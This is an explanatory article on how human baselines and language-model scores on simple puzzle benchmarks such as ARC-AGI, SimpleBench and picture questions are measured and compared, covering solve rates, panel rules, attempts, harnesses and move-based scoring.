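# Language models and human baselines on simple puzzles

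## What is compared when people and models take the same puzzle?

A language model is a computer program that has learned from an enormous body of text, and usually from images too, to write text in reply to what it receives. The best models now do research mathematics. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the prime numbers that had been open since 1859. He made it with Anthropic's model Claude. The proof consists of about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument, and has no version for human readers (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*). A day after its release, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified that the proof is correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

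That same week, a team at Google DeepMind published a very different test, *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), which put 544 elementary questions to 18 models. One question was how many coffee mugs in the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The five strongest models got 96 to 98% of the questions right on a single try, but they still occasionally missed questions that people find simple, and a model could get the same question right on one run and wrong on the next.

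Researchers compare people and models using benchmarks, which are fixed collections of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. When people take the same tasks, their result can serve as the human baseline, the figure that a model has to match. This baseline may be an average, a median, a panel's result or one good performer's score, and these can differ widely. People and models also rarely receive a puzzle in the same form, and researchers do not all mean the same thing when they call a puzzle "easy for people".

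### Four kinds of puzzle

The AI researcher François Chollet published the first set of ARC-AGI (Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus for Artificial General Intelligence) colour-grid puzzles in 2019. A task usually has two to five pairs of grids, each up to 30 by 30 cells, in up to ten colours. In every pair, the same unstated rule turns the input grid into the output grid. The solver works out the rule and applies it to a new input grid to fill in the output.

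In ARC-AGI-1, the original set, a single rule such as "objects fall down" is often enough to solve a task. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, has tasks that combine rules. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which the solver must crop the grid to a framed rectangle, rescale the coloured objects and place each one in the hole that matches its shape. In another, the solver stacks shapes at the left or right edge, depending on a cue in the grid such as the colour of a shape's outline.

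The solver of a colour-grid puzzle has all the necessary information from the start, but in ARC-AGI-3, a set of small video games, the player has to find it. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit co-founded by Chollet, released the games in March 2026. The screen has 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours. The player has at most five keys, an undo button and a click, and nothing changes until the player acts. New players of ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview Game* learn from the start screen only that they must play to discover the "controls, rules, and goal".

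In ls20, one of the games, the player must match the colour, shape and rotation of a target and reach it before running out of energy, though the game looks at first like a maze (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025, *ARC-AGI 3 2025 July Demo*). *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (Liu, Warrier and colleagues, 2026) lists the rules of another game, BP35, as small regularities. Pressing left moves the player one cell to the left if that cell is clear, and does nothing if a solid block is there. Clicking a green support removes it. Gravity can point upwards, and then the player rises whenever the cell above is clear. People learn such rules mostly by trying something and watching what happens, and later levels add new rules or combine old ones.

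The ARC Prize Foundation (2026) calculates in *ARC-AGI-3* that random moves win the first level of the game ls20 once in 355 tries. This is acceptable because the first level of each game is a tutorial. For later levels, the designers checked that a million steps of random play produced no win.

SimpleBench has more than 200 multiple-choice questions in ordinary English, with no grids or moves. Many are trick questions. Ten are public. In the first one on SimpleBench's *Try Yourself* page, Beth drops whole ice cubes into a frying pan as each minute begins: four in the first, five in the second, an unstated number in the third and none in the fourth. She adds an average of five per minute while the pan is frying an egg. The task is to work out how many whole ice cubes are in the pan at the end of the third minute.

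Treated as arithmetic, the puzzle works out to 20 ice cubes in total, an average of five per minute over four minutes, so 11 must have gone in during the third minute. Both 20 and 11 are among the six options, but the right answer is 0 because, according to Artificial Analysis' *Public Simple Bench Questions*, the ice has probably melted.

Picture questions mainly test how well the solver sees the image. The answer to the mug question is four. Another item from the Google DeepMind set shows a neon sign, and the solver must list the colour of the third letter of each word. Epoch AI's *VPCT* page describes another kind of picture question, the Visual Physics Comprehension Test, which has 100 drawings of a ball above a series of ramps. The solver must predict which bucket the ball will land in.

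### What the model receives

People see these puzzles on a screen, but software converts them into numbers before a model processes them. The software splits text into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a number from a fixed list, so the model has no direct access to the letters inside a token. For pictures, an encoder usually divides the image into small patches and converts each patch into a list of numbers. If a detail is lost at that stage, the model cannot recover it by reasoning about the picture for longer.

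When the ARC Prize Foundation tests models on ARC-AGI-2, it gives them tables of whole numbers instead of pictures of the coloured grids, with a 3 where a person sees green and a 6 where a person sees magenta.

Seeing a game on a screen helps people more than it may seem. Sawtell-Rickson tried to write programs that would solve two of the preview games, with a language model filling in the code. About 80% of the code was for visual processing, and comparatively little was for planning the moves. He also noticed how much of his own knowledge he was giving the program unintentionally. For example, he had told it that a row of purple pixels at the top of the screen counted the remaining steps, which was obvious to him but would not be to a solver that had never encountered a game. Models can have an advantage too, because a model that receives a table of numbers has the exact value of every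 cell, whereas a person looking at a large grid may well miscount.

Most current models also write out their working before they answer. This working is often much longer than the answer, and in it the model can try an idea, check it and drop it. In the term "reasoning model", "reasoning" means this extra text and the computation that goes into it, whether or not the process resembles human thought. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* separately lists "base" models, which answer in one go. Reasoning models do much better on these puzzles. In March 2026, according to the ARC Prize Foundation, the newest base models still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1, a set on which an early reasoning model from OpenAI had scored 88% in late 2024.

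The comparison also includes the harness, the software around a model in a test. The harness determines what the model receives, what information it keeps between steps and which tools it has. This hardly matters for a single question about ice cubes, but it matters a great deal for a game that takes hundreds of moves, because a model keeps nothing from one move to the next unless the harness passes it on.

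When ARC-AGI-3 launched, the official set-up was minimal. The standing instructions began "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win", and otherwise covered only how to reply and what would carry over to the next turn. The harness in Han, Hu and colleagues' *VISTA* (2026) offers more support. Its instructions tell the model to state before each move what it expects to see and after each move what changed. They also tell it to keep its current understanding of the game in one file and use a second file as a scratchpad.

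ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, a results page from September 2026, shows how much this can matter. The same model scored 62.7% with a harness that kept only the notes the model chose to carry forward, and 99.9% with one that preserved its earlier reasoning. The two runs also used different effort settings, and the higher score came from the lower setting. A score on an interactive game therefore measures the model and the harness together. People also rely on memory when they play, but theirs is not considered separate equipment.

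### Three meanings of "easy"

Calling a puzzle easy for people most naturally means that most individuals can solve it. Kelly and colleagues use this sense when they describe their questions as tasks that a majority of people can complete. The ramp drawings are a clear case, though the evidence is thin. Epoch AI reports that three volunteers each got all 100 right. A puzzle set can also be easy in this sense when people make some mistakes. The human baseline on SimpleBench, from nine people, is 83.7%. Its makers once presented that figure as better than every model they had tested, but they have since struck out the claim on their home page.

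The ARC Prize Foundation's claim that people can solve 100% of the ARC-AGI-3 games is a good deal weaker than it sounds. Ten members of the public tried each game, and a game could be included in the benchmark if at least two of them finished every level, though many games had six or more finishers.

This property, panel solvability, differs from an average score because a panel can solve every game in a set even if none of its members could solve them all. ARC-AGI-2 meets a similar standard, with each task solved by at least two people, but across all attempts people solved only 66% of the test grids they tried. The phrase "100% solvable by humans" is therefore easy to misread as "a typical person scores 100%".

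"Easy" can also mean that a task needs no special knowledge. The designers of ARC-AGI-3 took this furthest by relying only on what psychologists call core knowledge, the basic expectations on which people build all their other knowledge: objects persist and collide, shapes have an inside and an outside, things fall, and some things pursue goals. They ruled out letters, numbers, recognisable pictures of things like keys or flowers, and even the convention that green means go.

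There is some evidence that the restriction worked for ARC-AGI-2. Chollet and colleagues compared participants' results with their occupation, programming skill, mathematical background and experience with puzzles, and found no clear relationship with any of them. These measures were self-reported and therefore imprecise, but if the test favored programmers, the comparison would probably have shown some sign of it.

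A task can be easy in one of these ways but not in the others. A large maze requires no special knowledge, but people still get lost in it. The ice-cube question requires knowing that a hot pan melts ice, and the neon sign requires recognizing where one word ends and the next begins. The rules of ARC-AGI-3 would exclude both, though most adults would probably find either one easier than a late level of ls20.

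### Why designers choose such tasks

A model is trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, so if it beats a person on a medical exam, the result may mostly reflect what it has stored. The score gives little indication of how the model would do on a new kind of problem. A puzzle that requires almost no knowledge removes much of the model's advantage. It roughly measures the ability to handle something new, which Chollet had wanted to test since 2019.

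For the comparison to work, the puzzles have to be new. Designers at the ARC Prize Foundation checked this by asking whether one program could solve two different games while being at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. If so, the games were probably too similar. The designers also tried to avoid resemblance to existing video games.

The "roughly" is still needed, because people come to the test with years of experience with games and gadgets. One player whom Liu and colleagues recorded thought an object in BP35 was a teleport pipe like those in Mario games, until the game didn't behave that way.

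It is harder to make sure that a puzzle is new to a model. Anything on the internet may end up in its training data, a problem known as contamination. The usual defence is a hidden test set, which contains tasks that the benchmark's makers never publish. Of the 135 games in ARC-AGI-3, 25 are public. Another 55 are semi-private: the foundation uses them to test commercial models over the internet and accepts a small risk of leaks. The last 55 are reserved for its own competition and are more tightly guarded. Kelly and colleagues released only about a fifth of their questions.

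Even when a benchmark's test tasks are hidden, a model can learn their style from public ones. When the ARC Prize Foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think on ARC-AGI-2, the model's reasoning referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta". Those are the right colours for the numbers in the grids, but the instructions had not mentioned colours or named the benchmark. The foundation concluded that the model's training had included a lot of ARC-AGI material. It therefore made the hidden games of ARC-AGI-3 harder than the public ones and deliberately different from them.

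Kelly and colleagues at Google DeepMind cared less about novelty than about how reliably models do things that users take for granted. Each question in the original set had to be easy to explain and solvable without expertise, and a model's failure on it had to look absurd. At least one of five models also had to have failed it at least once in four tries. The benchmark therefore collects known weak spots, so a model that misses 3% of it would very likely miss a smaller share of easy questions picked at random.

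## What does a human solve rate measure?

A solve rate is a fraction, so it depends on what counts as a solution and whose attempts are counted. Researchers define both differently, and their results can differ widely even for the same puzzles. ARC-AGI-3 is a good example because the ARC Prize Foundation has published records of 342 human attempts at the benchmark's 25 public games.

### Two figures for the same games

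The foundation tested its games on 458 members of the public in San Francisco, according to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*. They attended a 90-minute session, received about $130 plus $5 for each game they solved, and were told nothing about AI or the foundation. Under the first-run condition, each person saw a game only once and had one attempt at it.

People finished every level in 145 of the 342 attempts (42%). The solve rate varies widely between games. All ten players of r11l finished it, but only two of the 14 players of BP35, the game in which gravity can point upwards, did. Only six of the 25 games were finished by more than half of their players.

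Only those six games are easy in the sense that most individuals can solve them, whereas the foundation's 100% figure refers to panel solvability.

The 42% also depends on the averaging method. One game, lp85, accounts for 54 of the 342 attempts, and only 15 of those succeeded. If every game counts equally, the average rises to 45%.

The rule that a player must finish every level matters more. Two players finished all nine levels of BP35 and four more completed eight. The ten best players all completed at least six. In ft09, which has six levels, four of ten players finished, but five completed two levels or fewer. BP35 looks much harder by solve rate, at 14% against 40%, although its typical player got further. A model's official score gives credit for each completed level and depends on the number of moves, so the difference between that score and 42% means little.

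momom2, in *momom2's shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, called the launch claim of 100% for people and under 1% for AI "basically p-hacking", that is, choosing the analysis to get a striking result. From the graphs in the foundation's report, and with help from Claude, momom2 put the average human score somewhere between 40 and 80%. The me­thod behind the launch claim is certainly lopsided, since any two members of a panel can win a game for people, while each model has to earn its score alone. Still, the foundation stated its rule openly. A matching test for models would run each game ten times and count it if two runs succeeded.

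On the harder, hidden games, the human solve rate is probably below 42%.

### What a panel of ten lets through

Suppose that a share p of the population would solve a certain game on a first encounter, and that ten people picked at random play it. The chance that none of them solves it is (1 − p)¹⁰. The chance that exactly one does is 10p(1 − p)⁹. In every other case at least two people solve the game and it passes, so the chance of passing is

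1 − (1 − p)¹⁰ − 10p(1 − p)⁹.

| Share of people who can solve the game | Chance that it passes | Average solve rate in panels that pass it |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% | 50% |
| 30% | 85% | 34% |
| 20% | 62% | 28% |
| 10% | 26% | 23% |
| 5% | 9% | 21% |

A game that only one person in five can solve is therefore more likely to pass than to fail. A game that one person in ten can solve passes about a quarter of the time, and when it does, its recorded solve rate is too high, because at least two people on the panel must have solved it. The published solve rates of the hardest games will therefore tend to be too high.

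Hard games can also be tested again. When too few people solve a game, its developer studies where players got stuck, revises it and sends it back for testing. The revision presumably helps, but even if it changed nothing, a one-in-ten game would have a 46% chance of passing at least one of two panels. Larger panels also make passing more likely. The foundation's report, *ARC-AGI-3*, gives the number of testers as exactly ten per game, but 20 of the 25 public games have more than ten attempts. With 14 players and the same requirement of two solvers, the one-in-ten game passes 42% of the time. Some of the extra attempts may have come after a game had already qualified, in which case they did not help it pass.

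None of this shows how many very hard games are in the benchmark, which depends on what the developers submitted. The foundation tested 414 candidates and kept 135, but it did not necessarily drop the rest because people failed them. Few of the public games were close to the filter's cutoff. Only BP35 and sp80 have just two solvers, and 16 of the 25 have at least five.

With so few players, the solve rate for any single game is very uncertain. For two successes in 14 attempts, the usual 95% interval (the range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well) runs from 2% to 43%. Ten successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true rate as low as 69%. The table is therefore weak evidence that one game is harder than another, unless their rates are as far apart as those of BP35 and r11l. It is much stronger evidence that the average rate is well below 100%.

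### From 84% to 60% on the colour grids

The older colour-grid puzzles have a longer record of human testing, which began with *Fast and flexible* (2021). Johnson, Vong and colleagues recruited 95 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, and paid $7.50, with a possible $1 bonus, for ten tasks. Participants had three attempts at each task and learned after each attempt only whether it was right. The average solve rate was a high 83.8%.

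Johnson and colleagues randomly drew 40 tasks from those in the ARC-AGI-1 training set that had a single test grid and an output of at most 15 by 15 cells. Even among these, only 38% of people solved the hardest task.

*H-ARC* (LeGris, Vong and colleagues, 2024) then tested all 800 public tasks on 1,729 Mechanical Turk workers, with about ten to twelve people per task. It paid them $10 for five tasks, again with a possible $1 bonus, and set no time limit for a task. People solved 76.2% of the training tasks and 64.2% of the evaluation tasks within three attempts. Recruitment and rules were much the same as in 2021, so most of the drop from 83.8% probably comes from the tasks.

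The number of attempts changes the result almost as much. On the evaluation tasks, people's solve rate was 47.8% after one attempt, 60.2% after two and 64.2% after three. Models get two attempts, partly because some tasks are ambiguous and a wrong first answer may be a reasonable reading of the examples. The comparable human figure is therefore 60.2%, but when ARC Prize (2025) launched ARC-AGI-2, it listed the three-attempt figure of 64.2% in a table of two-attempt scores.

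The same table has two human results for ARC-AGI-2: 60% for the average and 100% for the panel. Both come from a study that Chollet and colleagues ran in San Diego with more than 400 members of the public. Participants worked alone at computers in a conference room, with at most 34 people at a time. They received $115 to $150 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each task solved.

The solve rates of 60.2% and 60% are probably similar because harder tasks and better conditions roughly cancelled out, not because the two sets are equally hard for people. Chollet and colleagues deliberately made the new tasks harder, but the San Diego participants who attempted them worked in a supervised room and earned over ten times as much as the online workers.

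In their later report, Chollet and colleagues give three more averages for ARC-AGI-2. Across all the candidate tasks, including ones the designers later rejected, people solved 8,277 of the 13,405 test grids they attempted, or 62%. For the final benchmark, the average is 66% if every attempt counts equally and 75% if every task does. The 75% figure probably partly reflects the public training set, where the designers put the tasks that most people found easy. The launch figure of 60% is the most relevant for a comparison with models, because ARC Prize reported it for the semi-private set on which it also scored the models.

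Under the panel rule, a task advanced if two people had each solved at least one of its test grids within two attempts. About a third of the tested tasks had more than one grid, so on those tasks the two people could, in principle, have solved different ones. The rule was therefore slightly looser than "two people solved every task" suggests. Chollet and colleagues later had two independent testers complete every task in the three evaluation sets, which largely removes this concern.

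### Nine people

The precision of SimpleBench's 83.7% human average depends on how much its nine participants' scores varied, but the benchmark's home page gives only the average. If the scores had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, for example, the 95% margin of error would be about 2.3 × 10 / √9, or 7.7 points, so the average for similar people could plausibly lie between 76% and 91%.

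SimpleBench has since struck out the comparison that put people 1.8 points ahead of the best model, Claude Fable, which scored 81.9%. That gap would exceed the margin of error only if the standard deviation among the nine people were at most a little over two points, and people rarely score that uniformly on a test of trick questions. The figures therefore could not show that people were ahead, and a model that scores 85% is not clearly ahead of people either.

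The margin is also valid only if the nine were a random sample of the people they represent. Participants are often the people who were easiest to recruit. According to *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026), researchers commonly use graduate students or collaborators.

In *VISTA*, reaching the human reference means different things on different benchmarks. For GameWorld, a set of 170 tasks in video games, the reference is the score of one computer science graduate student, the less experienced of the two who took the test. For AI GameStore, another set of games, it is the median score of research participants recruited through the website Prolific, who had two minutes per game. For BabyVision, it comes from 16 adults who all had at least a bachelor's degree.

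A small study can still be clear about whom it describes. *Game2Player* (2026) reports that 15 participants succeeded at 51.8% of the tasks in PlayerBench, a new set of video games, with at most ten minutes per attempt. The paper describes this as the result of a population of first-time players, not of an expert. It gives no panel figure alongside the 51.8%, so readers are unlikely to mistake that rate for 100%.

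### How hard did people try?

The best objection to using averages is that they understate what people can do. A bored or hurried participant may fail a puzzle she could have solved, whereas a model does not get bored.

LeGris and colleagues regard their average solve rates as typical of a Mechanical Turk worker at the rate they paid, and they expect that different pay or more time pressure would have changed the results. They contrast this with competence, meaning whether any person can solve a task in principle, and people do far better by that measure. Of the 800 tasks, 790 were solved by at least one person and over 90% by at least three.

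Many people in the ARC-AGI-3 data appear to have stopped early. The foundation asked players to wrap up after 20 minutes and cut them off at 30, but half of the unsuccessful attempts lasted less than six minutes. Successful attempts typically took longer. Most of the people who failed had therefore not run out of time on that game, though they may well have been stuck.

The pay gave participants a reason to abandon hard games. Each solved game earned $5 regardless of difficulty, and the session lasted 90 minutes in any case, so switching to an easier game was often the sensible choice. A small group did this very quickly, and the foundation excluded their sessions because it thought they had misunderstood the incentives. They might in fact have understood the incentives best. Others who did the same thing less blatantly presumably stayed in the data.

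Whether people who give up on a puzzle lower the solve rate depends on what counts as an attempt. In the ARC-AGI-2 study, looking at a task for more than five seconds counted, so someone who skipped a puzzle after ten seconds was counted as failing it. In the ARC-AGI-3 study, an attempt needed more than 30 moves. Players who gave up before that were not counted, which raises the rate.

There is less evidence on how much motivation improves people's performance. *ChatBench* (2025) compared two pilot studies in which people answered maths questions, alone or with a chatbot, and only one of the pilots paid extra for correct answers. Average accuracy was slightly higher with the extra pay in 19 of 27 comparisons, but only nine of the 27 involved people working alone. Maths questions are also a poor proxy for a game in which another 15 minutes of patience helps, so the result is only a weak reason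 to doubt that motivation explains much of the gap between 42% and 100%.

A second try helps more reliably. In the H-ARC study, the same people's solve rate on the evaluation tasks rose from 47.8% to 60.2% when they could submit another answer after learning that the first was wrong. Players of ARC-AGI-3 could restart a level but could not return to a game, so their 42% does not include any improvement from a second try at a game.

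This evidence supports the view that averages understate ability, but the panel figure is not necessarily the right replacement. The larger a panel is, the more puzzles at least two of its members will solve, even if no individual gets better. LeGris and colleagues expect that a thousand people per task would have solved more tasks than ten did. A panel result shows that an untrained person can find the solution, but not how many would find it if they all did their best.

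Some people get nearly everything right. Before ARC-AGI-1 had a proper human study, two people took its private tasks and scored 97% and 98%. Their scores are better evidence of what a single person can do than any panel's results, but we know too little about these two testers to treat them as representative of people in general.

The H-ARC results suggest that there may be no typical person. On the evaluation tasks, 33.8% of participants solved everything they tried and 16.7% solved nothing. If every participant had tried five tasks, with a 64% chance of solving each, about 11% would have solved all five and fewer than 1% would have solved none. Some participants left after a task or two, which makes both extremes more common, but too few did so to explain the whole difference. The 64% is an average over people who found the tasks manageable and people who solved none, whether for lack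 of ability or lack of interest.

### Who leaves and who never comes

Participants who drop out also make a solve rate uncertain. In the H-ARC study, 90 of 783 participants dropped out of the training part and 242 of 946 dropped out of the harder evaluation part. LeGris and colleagues calculated a lower bound by counting the missing tasks as failures and an upper bound by counting them as successes. For the evaluation part, where the average was 64.2%, the bounds were 55.9% and 68.9%. The researchers consider both extremes unrealistic, since people also leave because of technical trouble or lack of time.

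Selection starts earlier, when people decide whether to take part. Only 70% of those who registered for the ARC-AGI-2 sessions came. The ARC-AGI-3 sessions took place on Mondays, Wednesdays and Fridays at one location in San Francisco, which made attending much easier for some people than for others. Mechanical Turk workers are unusual in other ways, such as having plenty of practice at online tasks. It is hard to know whether these effects raise or lower the solve rate.

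Some human data can't provide a meaningful solve rate. Liu and colleagues recruited people through Prolific to play the 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games while thinking aloud. Participants had to pass an attention check first. The published collection has 144 runs by 64 people, and all the runs were successful. Such a collection is reasonable for studying how people learn a game, but using it as a baseline would give a human solve rate of 100%.

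### What a good baseline would need

Psychologists have dealt with most of these problems for decades, and several groups have turned their experience into advice for AI researchers. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* (Cowley, Natter and colleagues, 2022) recommends giving people and programs the same or closely matched tasks, running a small pilot first, and reporting how much participants differ. It also recommends using attention checks in online studies and excluding members of the research team from the sample.

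*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a proposal from Google DeepMind, recommends comparing a model with a large, demographically representative sample of adults who have at least finished upper secondary school. These people should get the same instructions, answer format and tools as the model. The result should be the percentage of people the model outperforms, with an estimate of its uncertainty.

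Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of dangerous chemical and biological knowledge, reports should give the number of participants, their qualifications, how the researchers recruited them and what resources they could use. Reports should also justify using a human figure that is neither an average nor the same measure as the model's, a rule that is especially relevant to these puzzles.

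Few baselines meet such standards. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* cites a 2025 review by Wei and colleagues, which found that baselines often use small or convenience samples, test people and models on different items, and omit uncertainty estimates.

By these standards H-ARC is the strongest of the puzzle studies. It has many participants and covers every public task. LeGris and colleagues report the spread, the dropouts and the results for one, two and three attempts, and they published every submission. In the few tasks with several test grids, people only had to solve the first, which is a small mismatch with the full task. SimpleBench is the weakest of the studies, since it tested nine people and reports only an average.

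The ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 studies are large, and their participants did not help design the puzzles. However, the studies depart from the advice by reporting a panel figure. The foundation has a good reason to report it, since it shows that people can solve the puzzles without training. That reason does not apply to a results table that lists the panel's 100% above the averages of individual models, as the table at the launch of ARC-AGI-2 did. That table did include the human average in the next row.

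None of the ARC studies used a representative sample, and ARC Prize calls its ARC-AGI-3 panel "uncontrolled". The studies also can't show what percentage of people a model outperforms on a whole benchmark, which is the figure Burnell and colleagues want. Each ARC-AGI-3 participant played about nine of 414 candidate games, so different people effectively took different tests. Calculating that percentage requires a group in which everyone takes the same test. The 16 adults who answered all 388 BabyVision questions are such a group, but each of them accounts for about six percentage points.

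Scoring against a single right answer can also be a problem. *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (2025) collected human answers to nine benchmarks of common sense and social understanding, each with one official answer per question. It recommends recording how sure people are and comparing models with the whole range of human answers. This matters little for a game that a player either wins or doesn't, but more for trick questions. The 16% of SimpleBench answers that people get wrong may include some based on sensible readings that the question's writer did not intend.

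The foundation's own documents sometimes differ on the basic facts that these standards require. For ARC-AGI-3, one document reports 458 participants and about $130 in base pay, while another reports 486 participants and $115 to $140. One describes weekly sessions, and the other describes three sessions a week. For ARC-AGI-2, a May 2025 summary by Chollet and colleagues mentions 400 people and 1,417 tasks, while their full report has 407 people and 1,848 test grids. The task and grid counts conflict less than they seem to, because some tasks have several grids.

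These differences are small and do not affect the 42%, which anyone can recompute from the list of games. They matter more for working out whom the foundation excluded. The 28 people who make up the difference between 458 and 486 might have joined later, or the foundation might have excluded their sessions for low effort. Excluding people who give up quickly makes a game look easier than it was for all participants.

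## How are attempts, moves and time counted?

A solve rate counts a puzzle solved at once the same as one solved on the third try after twenty minutes. The colour-grid benchmarks address this by limiting the number of answers, and ARC-AGI-3 by counting moves. The researchers also recorded time and cost, but neither affects the score.

### Attempts

On ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, a solver may submit two answers for each test grid and gets credit if either is correct. A second try helps a person more than it helps a model that answers the same question twice from scratch, because the person usually knows that her first answer was wrong and remembers how she arrived at it.

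Even so, in the study by LeGris and colleagues, only about a quarter of the people who failed an evaluation task on the first try solved it on the second, presumably because they were more likely to be facing a hard task, to be weaker solvers, or to have stopped trying.

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025) shows why ARC-AGI-3 allows only one attempt at each game. Over 1,200 people played three early games on the web, and some learned a game by heart, practising until they could finish it in the fewest possible moves. ARC Prize therefore counted only first runs. It didn't use even those for scoring, because someone might have played anonymously before logging in, and took its reference figures from the supervised sessions instead.

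"One attempt" still allows a player to restart the current level at any time. A restart counts as a move and cannot take the player back to a finished level, according to *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026). A player can therefore fail a level several times and still complete it, but with a higher move count.

The first-run condition also restricts people more than models. A person gets only one first run at a game, but testers can give a model as many as their budget allows, because it remembers nothing of earlier runs unless its harness or later training supplies that information. ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra at six effort settings with each of two harnesses, and its headline figures are the best score for each harness. Reporting the best score makes little difference for the harness that preserved the model's reasoning, where the six scores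 ranged from 96.7% to 99.9%. With the other harness, they ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%.

### One success or every success

Two measures describe what happens when a model tries the same task k times. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines pass@k as the chance that at least one of the k attempts is correct, and pass^k as the chance that all of them are. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, then

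pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ and pass^k = pᵏ.

With one attempt the two are equal. With four they are already far apart.

| Chance of success on one try | pass@4 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|
| 97% | 99.9999% | 88.5% |
| 90% | 99.99% | 65.6% |
| 75% | 99.6% | 31.6% |
| 50% | 93.8% | 6.3% |

The best models perform roughly as the first row shows on the elementary questions that Kelly and colleagues collected. Both "nearly perfect" and "fails more than one question in ten" would be true descriptions of such a model.

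The table assumes that the model is equally likely to miss every question. At the other extreme, a model might always miss the same 3% of questions and always get the rest right, so pass@4 and pass^4 would both be 97%. For a set with an average of 97%, pass^4 must be between 88.5% and 97%. A large gap between pass@4 and pass^4 therefore suggests random slips, and a small one suggests that the model misses the same questions each time. A single run of a benchmark cannot distinguish these two kinds of error.

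Anthropic recommends pass@k when one working solution is enough and pass^k when users need the right result every time. It adds that if a strong model fails a task in all 100 of 100 attempts, the task is usually broken. The two-person rule for the ARC puzzles also guards against broken tasks.

Studies sometimes give people something like a pass@k score. The three-attempt figures from LeGris and colleagues are one example, and *CREATE* (2026) has another. *CREATE* asked people and eleven models to find the concept that links a set of pictures. At least one participant found it within three attempts for 56 of 80 puzzles, and at least one model found it for 39 with the plainest instructions. Pooling many solvers raises both totals, so they are at least biased in the same direction. The best single model, Claude Opus 5.5, solved about 26 of the 80.

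A pass^k score is much harder to find for people. None of the puzzle studies gave the same person the same puzzle repeatedly, and doing so would mostly test memory. The closest result is Epoch AI's report that three volunteers each got all 100 ramp drawings right, but these were three different people, not one person trying three times. A proper test would need several new versions of each puzzle. Until someone runs one, it is hard to judge how unusual a model is when it answers an easy question correctly on one attempt and wrongly on another. People also make mistakes on questions like these, probably less often than models, but nobody has measured the difference.

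### From moves to a score

The games in ARC-AGI-3 allow a finer measure, the total number of moves a player makes. This total includes the moves needed to find out how a game works and those needed to carry out a plan. A move is any input that affects the game. Reasoning, calls to software tools and retries inside the model are not counted.

The foundation converts the count into a score called RHAE, or Relative Human Action Efficiency, which it adapted from a measure used in robot navigation. For each level it compares h, the number of moves in the human reference, with a, the number the player made:

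level score = (h / a)².

If the reference is 10 moves, a player scores 100% for finishing the level in 10 moves, 25% for 20 and 1% for 100. An unfinished level scores zero. The foundation squares the ratio because otherwise a player who needed twice as many moves as a person would still get half the credit.

Level scores are capped at 115% so that one lucky shortcut doesn't dominate the result. The formula printed in *ARC-AGI-3* applies this cap before squaring, which would allow a level score of 132% and contradict the accompanying text. The official scoring program squares first, according to *Workspace Optimization* (2026). A player therefore reaches the maximum with about 7% fewer moves than the reference.

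The game score is a weighted average of the level scores, where each level's weight is its number. In a six-level game the weights add up to 21, so the first level is worth 1/21 of the score and the last 6/21. The game score also cannot exceed the weighted share of levels completed. A player who does not complete the last of six levels gets at most 15/21, or 71%, however well she played the others. The benchmark score is the unweighted average over all games.

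Suppose a player finishes the first five levels with 10% fewer moves than the reference and the sixth with 10% more. The player scores 115% on each of the first five levels and 83% on the sixth. The weighted average is 106%, which the limit reduces to 100%. *Witness* (2026), a puzzle benchmark that borrows the measure, points out that good play on one level can make up for wasteful play on another but never for an unsolved level.

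To save money, the foundation also stops a model on any level once it has used five times the reference number of moves, whereas people had only a time limit. The familiar example of 100 moves against 10 could never occur in an official run, because the model would have to stop at 50. The foundation considers the effect on scores negligible, since a level completed at that point earns only 4%. That is right for the level itself, but levels open in order, so a model that gets stuck on the second level also loses the chance to do well on the rest.

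### From the second-best person to the median

When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, a model's efficiency was measured against the second-best of ten first-time players, and its score on any level was capped at 100%. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* warned that scores for people and models were not on the same scale, because the 100% for people was a panel result, while a model's score compared its efficiency with that of one of the best players.

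The criticism was fair. If the second-best person needed 20 moves to solve a level and a typical person needed 30, the typical person would have scored 44% under the launch rule, despite solving it. Using fewer moves than the second-best person on other levels wouldn't have made up for this, because extra efficiency earned no credit.

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026) records that the foundation changed both rules on 14 April. The reference became the median person on each level, and the maximum level score rose to 115%. ARC Prize gave two reasons, based on nearly a million results that players and developers had submitted on the public games. First, in at least one level, players had to make an early choice with no way of knowing which option was right, and the wrong one could put the lowest move count out of reach. A reference set by one exceptional player therefore partly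 measured luck. Second, someone could easily beat the reference on almost every level and still score below 100% overall because of one weak level. In the six-level example above, the overall score would have been 95% under the old maximum.

According to ARC Prize, the new rules raised scores by about half a percentage point. Fifteen of the public games also changed that day, so *Workspace Optimization* cautions against comparing earlier results with later ones.

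The "median person" is the median among only those who completed the level, and may be a different person on each level. When an even number of people finish, the foundation takes the slower of the two in the middle. So if four people finish, the reference is third place, and if two or three finish, it is second place, as it was before the revision. In five of the 25 public games, only two or three people finished the last level, which counts the most, so the revision did not change the choice of person there. In the easy game r11l, which all ten players finished, the reference for the last level moved from second place to sixth.

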